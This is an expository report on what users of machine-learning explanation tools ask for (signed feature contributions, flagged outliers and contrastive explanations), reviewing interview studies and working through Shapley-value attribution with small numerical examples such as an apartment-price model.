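# What users of machine-learning explanation tools ask for: signed contributions, marked outliers and contrastive explanations

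## Explanation tools and the terms needed to discuss them

An explanation tool is software that shows why a machine-learning model made a particular prediction, or how the model behaves in general. Banks use machine-learning models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to estimate patients' risk of disease. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make them understandable.

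People who use or study these tools have asked for three things: that a tool separate what raised a prediction from what lowered it, that it point out unusual cases and groups of cases, and that it explain why one thing happened rather than another, as people tend to do when they explain things to each other. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) lists separating positive from negative contributions and marking unusual cases as requirements for its own tool. The third request owes most to Tim Miller, a computer scientist who surveyed social science research on everyday explanation.

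It matters whether tools do these things because people act on what the tools show them. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who is turned down by an automated credit-scoring system and wants to know why, whether the decision was fair and what could change it. Suppose a chart ranks income, debts and length of employment by importance. The applicant can do little with this ranking unless the chart also shows which features counted against the application. The loan officer may worry that the applicant is too unlike earlier borrowers for the score to be trusted, and the ranking doesn't show that. If the applicant wants to know why a colleague on a similar salary got the loan, a list of everything that went into the score may make the one relevant difference hard to find.

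### Models, features and predictions

In this report, a model is a formula or program that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction, such as a price or a probability. Each kind of fact is a feature, so an apartment's features might be its size and its number of bathrooms. Developers usually train a model instead of writing its formula by hand. During training, an algorithm adjusts the formula until its predictions come close to the known outcomes of past cases. The developers then apply the model to new cases. In symbols, a case is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), one for each of d features, the model is a function f, and the prediction is f(x).

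Some models are simple enough to read. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, called its coefficient, and adds up the results. A neural network may need millions of multiplications for a single prediction, and a person would learn nothing from reading through them. People call such a model a black box. Many explanation tools therefore use only the model's inputs and predictions. *Methods Overview* (Molnar, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes the common procedure: take a sample of the data, change something in it, collect the model's predictions for the changed data, and summarise how the predictions change.

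*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) defines a local explanation as one for a single prediction and a global explanation as one that describes the behaviour of the entire model. For example, a local explanation could show why an applicant got a low score, while a global one could show how income affects scores at the bank. Global explanations usually rest on averages, which can hide how the model behaves in a subgroup, meaning a part of the data that shares certain feature values, such as all one-bedroom apartments. *From Global to Regional Explanations* (2026), a research note from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), warns that a single global explanation can mislead when a model behaves differently in different subgroups.

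### What a user sees

The most familiar display is the feature attribution chart, which gives each feature a number, its attribution, for its part in one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" Each attribution is measured from a baseline, a reference prediction that is often the model's average over some set of data. A signed contribution is an attribution that is positive if the feature raised the prediction above the baseline and negative if it lowered it.

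SHAP, a widely used method and software package, computes its attributions from Shapley values, an idea from game theory about how to divide a joint result fairly. The software's documentation page *waterfall plot* describes the chart of that name, which starts at the bottom with the model's expected output. Each row then moves the value up with a red bar or down with a blue one until it reaches the prediction for this case. In the documentation's example, a model predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The bars measure log-odds rather than percentage points of probability, which is the default for models of that type.

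LIME, an older method, also produces a bar for each feature. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model, giving the closest copies the most weight. The bars are the linear model's coefficients, so they show roughly how the prediction changes near this case when a feature changes. A SHAP chart can look much alike, but its bars show a different quantity, each feature's share of the distance from the baseline.

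Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both put the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline. Any one chart is therefore only one possible account of a prediction.

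A partial dependence plot is a global display that shows the values of one feature on the horizontal axis and the model's average prediction on the vertical axis. To find the average prediction for two bathrooms, the tool sets every apartment in the data to two bathrooms, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the predictions. This can produce impossible cases. Kleinau and colleagues give the example of bicycle rentals, where changing the month but not the season pairs July with winter.

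An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot draws one curve for each case. The tool varies a single feature of that case, keeps the rest fixed, and plots the predictions. The average of all the curves is the partial dependence plot. *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, shows what the average can hide, using a model that predicts the risk of cervical cancer. For most women, the predicted risk rises at around age 50, but for a few whose predicted risk is already high when they are young, it changes little with age.

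A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed version of a case for which the model would have given a different output. For example, the bank's model would have approved this loan if the applicant had owed 2,000 dollars less. Such an explanation usually needs no chart. Arya and colleagues describe the method as a search for a minimal change that would alter the decision. Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the changed case through the model, which is partly why Molnar thinks counterfactuals can work well for justifying a prediction. Molnar is warier of using SHAP and LIME for this purpose when the stakes are high, since their attributions are estimates added on top of the model.

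A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" by citing the difference between the two. The term does not refer to a type of chart.

All of these displays describe the model, which may be wrong about the world. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business-research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5 percent treated the explanations as evidence about the world. In one of their examples, a paper used SHAP results as a guide to which smartphone features customers prefer, but the results showed only which features the model relied on to make its predictions. Wang and colleagues argue that such explanations can suggest hypotheses about the data but cannot confirm them.

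### Who the explanations are for

Different people can need very different explanations of the same prediction. Data scientists build the model and want to find its faults. Domain experts, such as doctors and loan officers, know the subject well and use the model's output to help them decide. The patients and applicants affected by those decisions may never see the model. According to Zhong, a developer may inspect the data or the model's structure, an expert may ask whether a prediction fits existing knowledge in the field, and an affected person may ask why it happened or what could change it.

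Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, add auditors and compliance officers, who check a model for fairness and regulatory compliance. Developers, they say, know much about the technology and little about the domain, doctors and bankers the reverse, and patients and customers usually little about either. They say global explanations mostly suit developers and auditors, while local ones suit people dealing with a single case. I would not treat this division as strict, because Molnar also recommends local explanations to developers for investigating odd cases and the model's worst errors, and Dhar and colleagues list SHAP and LIME as best suited to developers and auditors.

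*Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) contrasts clinicians, who typically want to inspect each feature's contribution, with patients, who need an explanation that they can follow and that does not alarm them. An explanation that does not fit its reader can lead to misplaced reliance on the model even when the evidence in it is correct.

The tools have not served these groups equally. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) studied how organisations used explanations and found that most deployments were for engineers debugging their own models, not for the people whom the models affected. The balance may have shifted since then. It still matters which group asks for a better tool, because an explanation that helps an engineer find a fault may be useless to a rejected applicant.

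### Two apartments

A small example makes the three requests easier to compare. It uses a model that Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, built for an experiment in which members of the public estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The researchers trained a linear model on apartment sales from 2013 to 2015 in a single New York neighbourhood, the Upper West Side, and rounded its coefficients to make them readable:

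predicted price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The price is in dollars, and the formula subtracts a fixed 260,000 for every apartment. It has no term for bedrooms, so two apartments that differ only in their number of bedrooms get the same predicted price. The formula is crude, but it accounts for 82 percent of the variation in the sale prices. It is useful here because it is small enough to understand without special software. A reader can check with pencil and paper what an explanation ought to show, which is impossible with a neural network.

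The case to explain is an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model predicts a price of 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = 1,516,000 dollars. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented this apartment, so there is no sale price to check the prediction against. They designed it to exploit the large coefficient for bathrooms, and they consider the prediction much too high because the model ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

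For comparison, the model prices an ordinary apartment with one bathroom and 800 square feet at 350,000 + 800,000 − 260,000 = 890,000 dollars. This comparison was not part of the experiment's design, although the practice examples included a two-bedroom apartment with these measurements, which sold for 649,000 dollars. The model's price can therefore be far from the sale price for ordinary apartments too.

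Three people might want different explanations of the predicted price of 1,516,000 dollars. The seller wants to know which features of the apartment raised the price and which lowered it. An estate agent deciding whether to advertise at that price asks whether anything about the apartment is so unusual that the prediction deserves less trust. A buyer who has just seen the ordinary apartment asks why the model prices this one at 1,516,000 dollars rather than 890,000, even though it is smaller.

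## What practitioners say they want, and how they were asked

FINCH, the tool whose requirements include signed contributions and marked outliers, is meant for machine-learning experts. Its charts show how the average prediction varies with one feature, first for all the data and then for cases similar to the one under study. Before building FINCH, Kleinau and colleagues reviewed earlier research and talked to three machine-learning experts, ranging from a graduate student to a professor. Using an example about predicting rain, the experts described or sketched what they would need to see. They also said what they had liked and found lacking in earlier explanation tools.

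The first requirement is that experts can understand feature interactions. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In FINCH's bicycle data, for example, rentals usually peak at rush hour but peak in the afternoon at weekends, so the hour interacts with the day of the week. The apartment model has no interactions, since an extra bathroom adds $350,000 to the price of any apartment. The second requirement is to separate positive from negative contributions, whether they come from single features or interactions. FINCH's charts do this with a line at the mean prediction, a red background above it and a blue one below. The third requirement is to highlight subgroups, outliers and special characteristics.

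It is hard to tell how much of this came from the three experts. For the second requirement, Kleinau and colleagues cite a paper by SHAP's developers and write that machine-learning experts prefer to see whether a contribution is positive or negative. For the third, they cite Tim Miller's survey and report that the experts wanted to know what was unusual about the current case. They do not say how many experts raised each point. They also do not mention subgroups when describing what the experts wanted, although the requirement includes them.

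Kleinau and colleagues then tested the finished tool with five machine-learning experts. The participants learned to use it on the bicycle data, answered questions about a diabetes data set while thinking aloud, and filled in questionnaires. FINCH scored 82 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire about ease of use. Kleinau and colleagues call this score excellent. The participants agreed that the tool distinguishes positive from negative contributions and emphasises what is unusual in the data. But all five struggled with an optional view that separates a feature's own effect from its interaction with other features, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

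The test shows that a few people from the intended audience could use the tool and see that it had the features its designers planned, but not that these were the right features. Nobody did the same tasks with a different tool, or with a version of FINCH that lacked the colours and marks, so the test cannot show whether these helped anyone understand a prediction. One of the five had also taken part in the discussions about requirements, so they were judging a tool built partly to their own wishes.

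### Wishes, preferences and benefits

When researchers write that users "want" something from an explanation tool, they may have any of three kinds of evidence. A stated wish is what people say they would like, often before the thing exists. A preference is a choice or rating made after seeing one or more displays. A measured benefit is an improvement in what people can do, such as finding a model's mistakes, compared with people who did not have the display. The seller of the three-bathroom apartment might ask for a chart with red and blue bars, and like it better than a plain ranking of features, but the chart might not help the seller choose a better asking price.

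*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reports a study of ELIA, a tool that explains the workings of language models, the systems behind chatbots. In the study, 18 computer science undergraduates rated three of the tool's pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. The heatmap on the feature attribution page got the lowest rating for ease of use, a median of 3 out of 5. On the comprehension questions, students with little knowledge of language models did almost as well as more experienced ones. The tool may have helped the novices, but measuring that would require a comparison with students who answered without it.

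Ratings can also go up for reasons that have little to do with usefulness. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes workshops and a pilot study in which clinicians said that local explanations increased their trust in a model, particularly when the explanations fitted what they already knew. But a model can give a wrong prediction for reasons that look medically sensible, and a doctor who trusts it more because of those reasons is worse off.

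In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About three quarters said explanation methods had helped moderately or significantly. Yet 44 percent said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and only 12 percent had evaluated their explanations with a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

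Researchers seldom measure benefits either, at least in machine learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and only 11 percent included a user study. User studies are more common in human-computer interaction, which produced most of the interview studies below. In those interviews, practitioners say what they wish for and sometimes what they prefer.

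### How the larger studies asked

The most detailed list of what users ask comes from people who design products for them. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. (This is Sarah Miller, not Tim Miller.) The designers first listed the questions that users of their product asked about the AI. They then went through a set of prepared question cards, such as why the model made a certain prediction, and some of them ranked the cards by priority. Liao and colleagues had written the cards to match what existing explanation methods could answer. The listing came first to reveal questions the cards had missed, and 46 of the 170 questions the researchers collected fell outside the cards' categories. The study is limited because the designers were speaking for the users and all worked for one company.

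Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, talked to 22 practitioners, mostly data scientists, at 20 companies in fields from banking to healthcare. They asked when and why the practitioners needed to understand their models. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, most of them German, about their practices and difficulties. Neither study set out to compare displays, so both are better evidence about the difficulties practitioners face at work than about how a chart should look.

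*Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, by Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, reports interviews with 18 security practitioners, including analysts who respond to alerts about possible attacks. The interviewers described four kinds of explanation for an alert: the most important features, the model's confidence, similar past cases, and the relevant history of the suspicious file or address. Between 14 and 16 participants thought each kind would be helpful, so it is hard to tell from these numbers which is best. Most participants were also judging each kind from a description, not from experience. Seven said they had seen confidence scores in a security tool before, and only three said they had seen highlighted features. None of the four descriptions separated evidence for the model's verdict from evidence against it, so participants had no chance to say whether they preferred a display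 that did.

Some lists of user needs come from the literature rather than from interviews. *DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020) presents a tool for exploring a model through counterfactual explanations, both for single cases and for subgroups. It sets out five requirements for the tool, derived from ten earlier publications on the design of explanation tools. Three of the requirements concern subgroups: users should be able to select and refine them, see a summary of their counterfactuals, and compare them. Three medical students later tried DECE for 20 minutes each and gave their opinions. The requirements may well be sensible, but they should not count as further evidence that users asked for subgroups.

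More recent studies have tried to get closer to real situations. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes developers who gave clinicians a system that showed predictions without explanations, so that the clinicians' questions would reveal what was missing. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026), 13 participants read 12 use cases (step-by-step descriptions of how someone uses software) and noted where they would need an explanation. The researchers identified 153 needs. The number and type of needs differed considerably between systems, which is a reason not to generalise from FINCH's rain example or any other single product.

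### How often the three requests come up

Outside FINCH, hardly anyone asks for signed contributions. In the interviews by Liao and colleagues, one designer came closest, remarking that users who want to guard against their own biases might like to see "both positive and negative evidence". This designer worked on a tool that searched medical literature for doctors, so the evidence may have meant published findings for and against a treatment rather than the features of a model. One practitioner interviewed by Hong and colleagues won users' trust by guaranteeing that better grades would never count against an applicant. That guarantee covers how the prediction changes when grades improve, not whether a particular applicant's grades raised the prediction above the baseline.

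Practitioners may not have asked for signed contributions because they already have them. SHAP charts show signs, and SHAP and LIME were the methods that practitioners in the study by Habiba and colleagues named most readily. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 71 percent of respondents had used some form of feature attribution. The interviews are therefore not evidence against signed contributions, but they don't show a large unmet demand for them either.

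Unusual cases come up more often, although people mean different things by them. FINCH's experts wanted to know what was unusual about the case in front of them. The model builders in Hong and colleagues looked for edge cases, where the model is particularly uncertain or may behave unexpectedly. The designers at IBM said users tended to ask for an explanation after a surprising or abnormal result. These are separate problems for a tool. Software can detect from the data alone that the apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom is unusual, whatever price the model gives it, but whether the price is surprising depends on what the estate agent expected.

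Requests about subgroups are rarer and mostly indirect. Some of the user questions Liao and colleagues collected were about whether the training data covered critical subgroups. If a tool showed similar past cases, the security practitioners wanted those cases to come from the right group, such as the same part of the network or the last few months. One had found that similar cases from everywhere "confused people".

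Interviewees in several professions expressed a wish for contrast, though they did not use that term. In the ranking exercise at IBM, the question of why the model made a prediction often came top, but Liao and colleagues had put "why" and "why not" on the same card to save time, so the ranking does not separate the two. The designers' complaints are better evidence. One, who worked on a tool that predicts clothing sales, said LIME would answer that an item would not sell because it was boot cut, when the user would want to know whether a skinny cut would do better. Another said that highlighted keywords could not explain why a text model had made an error.

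A security analyst interviewed by Mink and colleagues asked a similar question about network traffic. If a tool flags traffic as malicious after letting identical traffic through earlier, the analyst wants to know what changed. According to Hong and colleagues, bank sales staff want to know why the model rejected a customer and what would get the customer approved. Each example comes from only one or two people, but they had different jobs and were answering different questions, so this request is less likely to be a product of how the researchers asked.

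The designers at IBM gave low priority to questions about what would happen if the input were different, and could recall only three such questions from users. Several designers did see uses for this kind of explanation once they were shown the card for it. Liao and colleagues suggest that people may not ask for a kind of explanation that few products offer. If that is right, counting spontaneous requests will underrate unfamiliar kinds of explanation.

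### What else people ask for

Many users want to try things out for themselves. All five participants in the FINCH test kept changing feature values to see the effect on the prediction, although interactivity was not one of the three requirements. A user-experience researcher told Hong and colleagues that questioning a model about different scenarios was more useful than seeing inside it. Mink and colleagues heard requests for filters and for a way to ask questions in ordinary language.

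People also want to know what to do next. One designer at IBM worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries, where the user can do nothing about the weather but might fix a smaller problem with a quick phone call. A data scientist in healthcare told Hong and colleagues that a list of the ten most important features was not very useful to doctors who could not act on any of them. The security practitioners wanted to know which addresses and ports to block, but one warned that specific instructions are riskier than general explanations because a wrong instruction could make matters worse.

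Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, catalogued such actions. They showed nine doctors and five teachers a mock-up of an AI system and asked them to talk through their decisions. The system recommended drug doses to the doctors and course levels for students to the teachers. The researchers recorded 60 actions that relied on 12 categories of information. Some took place in the system, such as opening a patient's record, and others outside it, such as calling a pharmacist. Mansi and colleagues also counted changes of mind as actions. They asked one doctor what would come of having information about the model's variables, and the doctor could think only of trusting the system more.

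Other requests concern the data. Some of the questions that Liao and colleagues collected were about sample size, bias and missing values. Two of the 14 practitioners in Habiba and colleagues' study stressed that good explanations depend on good data. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) reviews earlier research on users' needs and reports that people want to know how each feature is measured and what range its values can take. Participants in the tool tests made similar, smaller requests. FINCH's participants wanted units next to the numbers, and one of the medical students who tried DECE would have liked normal reference ranges because the histograms did not help much.

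*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* reports that clinicians who received predictions without explanations wanted to compare the predictions with their own judgment. This surprised the developers, who had expected them to ask how the system worked inside. Seeing what the system had detected helped the clinicians because they could check it against their own observations. One clinician pointed out that she would be accountable for the final decision.

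What people say they want may be a poor guide to how much an explanation should show, because they may ask for more in a survey than they have time to use at work. Clinicians surveyed in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) generally preferred more information, such as more highlighted words or more similar patients. In the workshops on medical devices, however, clinicians warned that LIME's charts could be confusing and slow to read in a busy clinic, especially when they needed to see how a combination of features had led to a diagnosis. This warning gives some independent support to FINCH's first requirement.

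The most common difficulty Habiba and colleagues recorded, mentioned by ten of the 14 practitioners, was explaining a model to people without technical training. Seven complained that there was no standard approach. The practitioners also disagreed about what explainability is. Some defined it as a way to build trust, others as a way to understand decisions or improve the model. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) found the same lack of consensus in its interviews with people who work with language software.

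Language models add another problem because they can write explanations in fluent prose. *ExCritique* (2026) reports interviews with nine AI practitioners and researchers about how they judge explanations from language models and image-reading models, especially when they have a whole data set of explanations to check. People checking that many explanations need help deciding which to believe.

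## Positive and negative contributions and the Shapley axioms

Kleinau and colleagues say that separating positive from negative contributions is one of the basic requirements for attribution methods outlined by Scott Lundberg and colleagues, who developed SHAP. The requirements specify mathematically how to divide a prediction among features, and none is explicitly about sign. Signs do follow from one of them, but they can be surprising even in a model with two features.

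### What a contribution measures

Take a case x and a reference case x′, such as the three-bathroom apartment and the ordinary one. The baseline is the model's prediction for the reference case, f(x′). An attribution method returns a signed contribution φᵢ (phi) for each feature i. Most of the methods that Sarpong and Commey survey aim to make these contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline:

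φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Contributions have the same units as the model's output, which for the apartments means dollars.

To find out what a feature contributed, a method has to compare predictions with and without it, but most models cannot run with a feature left out. The method therefore needs a value function, v, where v(S) stands for the model's output when only the features in the set S are available. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defines v(S) as the average prediction over cases that have the same values for the features in S. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) describes a simpler version that takes the missing values from a single reference case and is easy to calculate by hand.

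In the apartment model, when neither the number of bathrooms nor the area is available, v is the price of the ordinary apartment, $890,000. When only the number of bathrooms is available, v is $1,590,000, the predicted price of an apartment with three bathrooms and 800 square feet. When only the area is available, v is $816,000, the predicted price with one bathroom and 726 square feet. When both are available, v is the full prediction of $1,516,000.

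Adding the bathrooms first raises the price from $890,000 to $1,590,000, and adding them after the area raises it from $816,000 to $1,516,000, an increase of $700,000 either way. The area lowers the price by $74,000 whether it comes first or second. The signed contributions are therefore +$700,000 for bathrooms, which raised the seller's price, and −$74,000 for area, which lowered it. They sum to +$626,000, the gap between the two predicted prices.

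Contributions in a linear model are always this simple to calculate. Lundberg and Lee show that, if the features are independent, a feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. With the ordinary apartment in place of the average, this gives 350,000 × (3 − 1) for bathrooms and 1,000 × (726 − 800) for area.

### The Shapley value

When features interact, the amount that one of them adds depends on which others are already available, so a method needs a way to combine several different amounts into one contribution. SHAP uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the joint winnings of a group of players. In explanations, the features are the players and the prediction takes the place of the winnings:

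φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and d is the total number of features. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i, the change in output when i joins the features in S. The first bracket is the weight of that marginal contribution.

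Sarpong and Commey explain the weights as probabilities. If the features become available one at a time in a random order, the weight for S is the chance that the features ahead of i are exactly the ones in S. The Shapley value is therefore feature i's marginal contribution averaged over all possible orders. In a model with three features, the marginal contribution has a weight of 1/3 when i comes first and 1/3 when it comes last. When i comes second, either of the other two features may be ahead of it, and each case has a weight of 1/6.

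An exact calculation needs the value of v for all 2^d sets of features, which according to Sarpong and Commey is generally infeasible for more than 20 features. Software therefore usually estimates the Shapley values, for example from a random sample of feature orders, although a fast exact method exists for models built from decision trees. If a sampled contribution is close to zero, its sign may differ from one run to the next.

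### Shapley's four axioms

Shapley justified the formula by listing properties, or axioms, that a fair division should have and proving that only this formula has them all. To apply the axioms here, the baseline is subtracted from every value of v, so that v is zero when no features are available.

Efficiency requires the contributions to add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline. Symmetry requires two features to get equal contributions if they add the same amount to every set of features that contains neither of them. The null player axiom gives zero to any feature that never changes the output, such as the number of bedrooms in the apartment model. Additivity applies when a model is the sum of other models. If a company prices an apartment with one model and its parking space with another, each feature's contribution to the total must be the sum of its contributions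 to the two prices.

Sarpong and Commey sketch a proof that only one formula satisfies these axioms. It starts from simple value functions, each of which equals 1 if all the features in some group T are available and 0 otherwise. Features outside T get 0 by the null player axiom. Features in T share the value of 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency, so if there are three, each gets 1/3. Any other value function is a weighted sum of these simple ones, so its contributions follow from additivity, in a slightly stronger form that also covers multiples.

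The theorem assumes a finite number of features and a rule that obeys the axioms for every possible value function. It also takes v as given and does not specify how to build it from a model. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that different choices of v produce very different contributions from the same model, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless" as a reason to prefer any one of them.

### The three properties in the SHAP paper

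Lundberg and Lee consider a class of methods that explain a prediction as a starting value φ₀ plus one number for each available feature. They show that six existing methods, including LIME, have this form. They set out three properties and argue that only Shapley values satisfy all three.

Local accuracy requires φ₀ and the contributions to add up to the model's actual prediction. This is Shapley's efficiency axiom in another form. Missingness requires a feature missing from the original case to have a contribution of zero. All six existing methods satisfied it.

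Consistency requires that if a feature's marginal contributions are all at least as large in one model as in another, its attribution must be at least as large too. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate this with two models of disease risk. Model A gives a risk of 80 to a patient with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. Model B is the same except that a cough always adds 10. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20 in model A and 25 in model B.

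The older Saabas method, named after its author, assigns credit to features in the order a decision tree checks them. Model A checks fever first, and cough gets 40 of the 60 points by which a patient with both symptoms scores above the average. Model B checks cough first, and cough's credit drops to 25 of 65 points, even though cough matters more in Model B. Shapley values average over both orders, so from Model A to Model B cough's credit rises from 30 to 35 while fever's stays at 30.

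The names of these properties can be confusing. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives "additivity" as the game-theory name for local accuracy, but local accuracy is not the axiom about sums of models.

Lundberg and Lee's theorem also needs a correction. They relied on a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young, which uses efficiency, symmetry and a property much like consistency. They claimed that symmetry was redundant in their setting because consistency implied it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a mathematics thesis by van Batenburg (2025), gives a counterexample. The rule in it credits each feature with its marginal contribution in one fixed order of features, which satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency but not symmetry. If the output is 0 with no features, 1 with either of two features and 3 with both, the first feature in the order gets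 1 and the second gets 2, although they play identical roles.

Van Batenburg proves a corrected theorem that includes symmetry and restricts both symmetry and consistency to features present in the case. Van Batenburg also shows that the formula in Lundberg and Lee's theorem, as written, can violate local accuracy because it applies weights for sets without feature i to sets that contain i. The 2018 paper has the standard formula. These corrections do not change SHAP's calculations, but they mean that the three properties alone do not uniquely determine Shapley values.

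### Where the signs come from

FINCH cites the 2018 paper for its requirement. That paper repeats the three properties from the SHAP paper and does not add a requirement to separate positive from negative contributions. Its main criticism of other methods is that they are inconsistent. Red and blue bars appear only in its descriptions of charts.

Lundberg and colleagues use the signs of contributions in one of their tests. They trained a model to score the sentiment of tweets about airlines and used several attribution methods to identify the feature that lowered each score the most. They then replaced that feature's value with the value from another random tweet. Replacing a correctly identified feature should raise the score, and the score rose most for the features identified with SHAP. This is evidence that SHAP can find negative contributions, but it doesn't show that users need to see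 them.

The paper also does not show that machine-learning experts prefer signed contributions. In its user study, 34 people, recruited online without regard to expertise, divided model A's 60-point increase between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. Since both symptoms raised the risk, participants had little reason to use negative numbers.

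A weaker version of FINCH's claim is correct, because local accuracy makes some negative contributions unavoidable. If a prediction lies below the baseline, the contributions must add up to a negative number, so at least one must be negative. If it lies above the baseline, at least one must be positive. If it equals the baseline, the contributions are either all zero or include both positive and negative values.

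Local accuracy also prevents a method from dropping the minus signs. Without them, the apartment's contributions would add up to $774,000, not the difference of $626,000. But local accuracy does not require a negative contribution when the prediction is above the baseline. The apartment has a negative contribution only because its area is smaller than the ordinary apartment's.

Methods other than Shapley values can also give signed contributions. The Saabas method satisfies local accuracy and can give negative numbers, although it is inconsistent. LIME does not guarantee local accuracy, but its bars have signs because a linear model's coefficients can be negative. A tool could therefore meet FINCH's requirement with any of these methods, so choosing Shapley values needs a further reason, such as consistency.

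### When the sign is certain

The weights in the Shapley formula are all positive and add up to 1, so a feature's contribution lies between its smallest and largest marginal contributions. If the marginal contributions all have the same sign, the contribution has that sign too. Otherwise, its sign depends on their sizes and weights. In a model with ten features, each feature has 512 marginal contributions, and the chart shows only their weighted average.

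A model with two features is enough to produce a surprising sign:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 3x₁x₂

Let the case be (1, 1) and the reference case (0, 0), so the baseline is 0. Either feature alone gives an output of 1, but the two together give 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. The feature added first therefore raises the output by 1, and the feature added second lowers it by 2, from 1 to −1. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −½. The two contributions add up to −1, as local accuracy requires.

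Two medicines might each help a patient when taken alone but do harm together. A chart would show both with negative bars of equal length. A reader might conclude that each medicine was harmful and that the patient should stop both, but stopping just one of them, whichever it was, would change the output from −1 to +1.

Lundberg and Lee used a similar model to test whether SHAP matches human intuition. A patient's sickness score was 5 with only one of fever and cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. Whichever symptom is added first raises the score by 5, and the other then lowers it by 3. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of +1, even though removing either one would raise the score. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the score of 2 between the symptoms, and the participants' answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the other methods tested.

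| Feature | Change if it comes first | Change if it comes second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms, apartment model | +700,000 | +700,000 | +700,000 |
| Area, apartment model | −74,000 | −74,000 | −74,000 |
| Fever or cough, sickness score | +5 | −3 | +1 |
| x₁ or x₂, in x₁ + x₂ − 3x₁x₂ | +1 | −2 | −½ |

The sickness score and the model above follow the same pattern. If each feature alone adds a, and their combination subtracts c from the sum, each feature's Shapley value is a − c/2. The feature added second lowers the output when c is greater than a, but the Shapley values are negative only when c is greater than 2a. In the sickness score, a is 5 and c is 8, so the second feature lowers the score although both Shapley values are positive.

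For some models, the sign is certain without checking every set of features. In a linear model with a single reference case, a feature's marginal contributions are all equal, so they have the same sign. More generally, suppose that increasing a feature never lowers the output, whatever the values of the other features. If the feature's value is higher in the case being explained than in the reference case, its marginal contributions and Shapley value cannot be negative. This can fail when v is an average over cases that share the available values, because one feature may then carry information about another.

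Showing interactions separately can also make a sign easier to understand. Lundberg and colleagues define SHAP interaction values, which split each feature's contribution into a main effect and shares of its interactions with other features. In the model above, each feature's main effect of +1 and interaction share of −3/2 add up to −½. A chart of these numbers would show that each feature helps on its own and that the harm comes from combining them. This comes closer to FINCH's requirement, which also covers interactions.

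In FINCH, the user adds features one at a time, and the tool shades the gap between the previous curve and the new one. At the value of the case under study, this gap is roughly the new feature's marginal contribution in the order the user chose. Another order could give a gap with the opposite sign. The advantage over a Shapley value, which averages over all orders, is that the user can see which features were already included.

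### How charts show the sign

A bar chart of contributions gives each feature a bar that starts from a shared zero line. In SHAP's version, a bar's direction and colour both show the contribution's sign. For the apartment, a long bar for bathrooms would extend to one side and a short bar for area to the other. Conventions differ between tools. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a user study of several explanation charts, describes a LIME chart in which positive bars are orange and point left, while negative ones are blue and point right.

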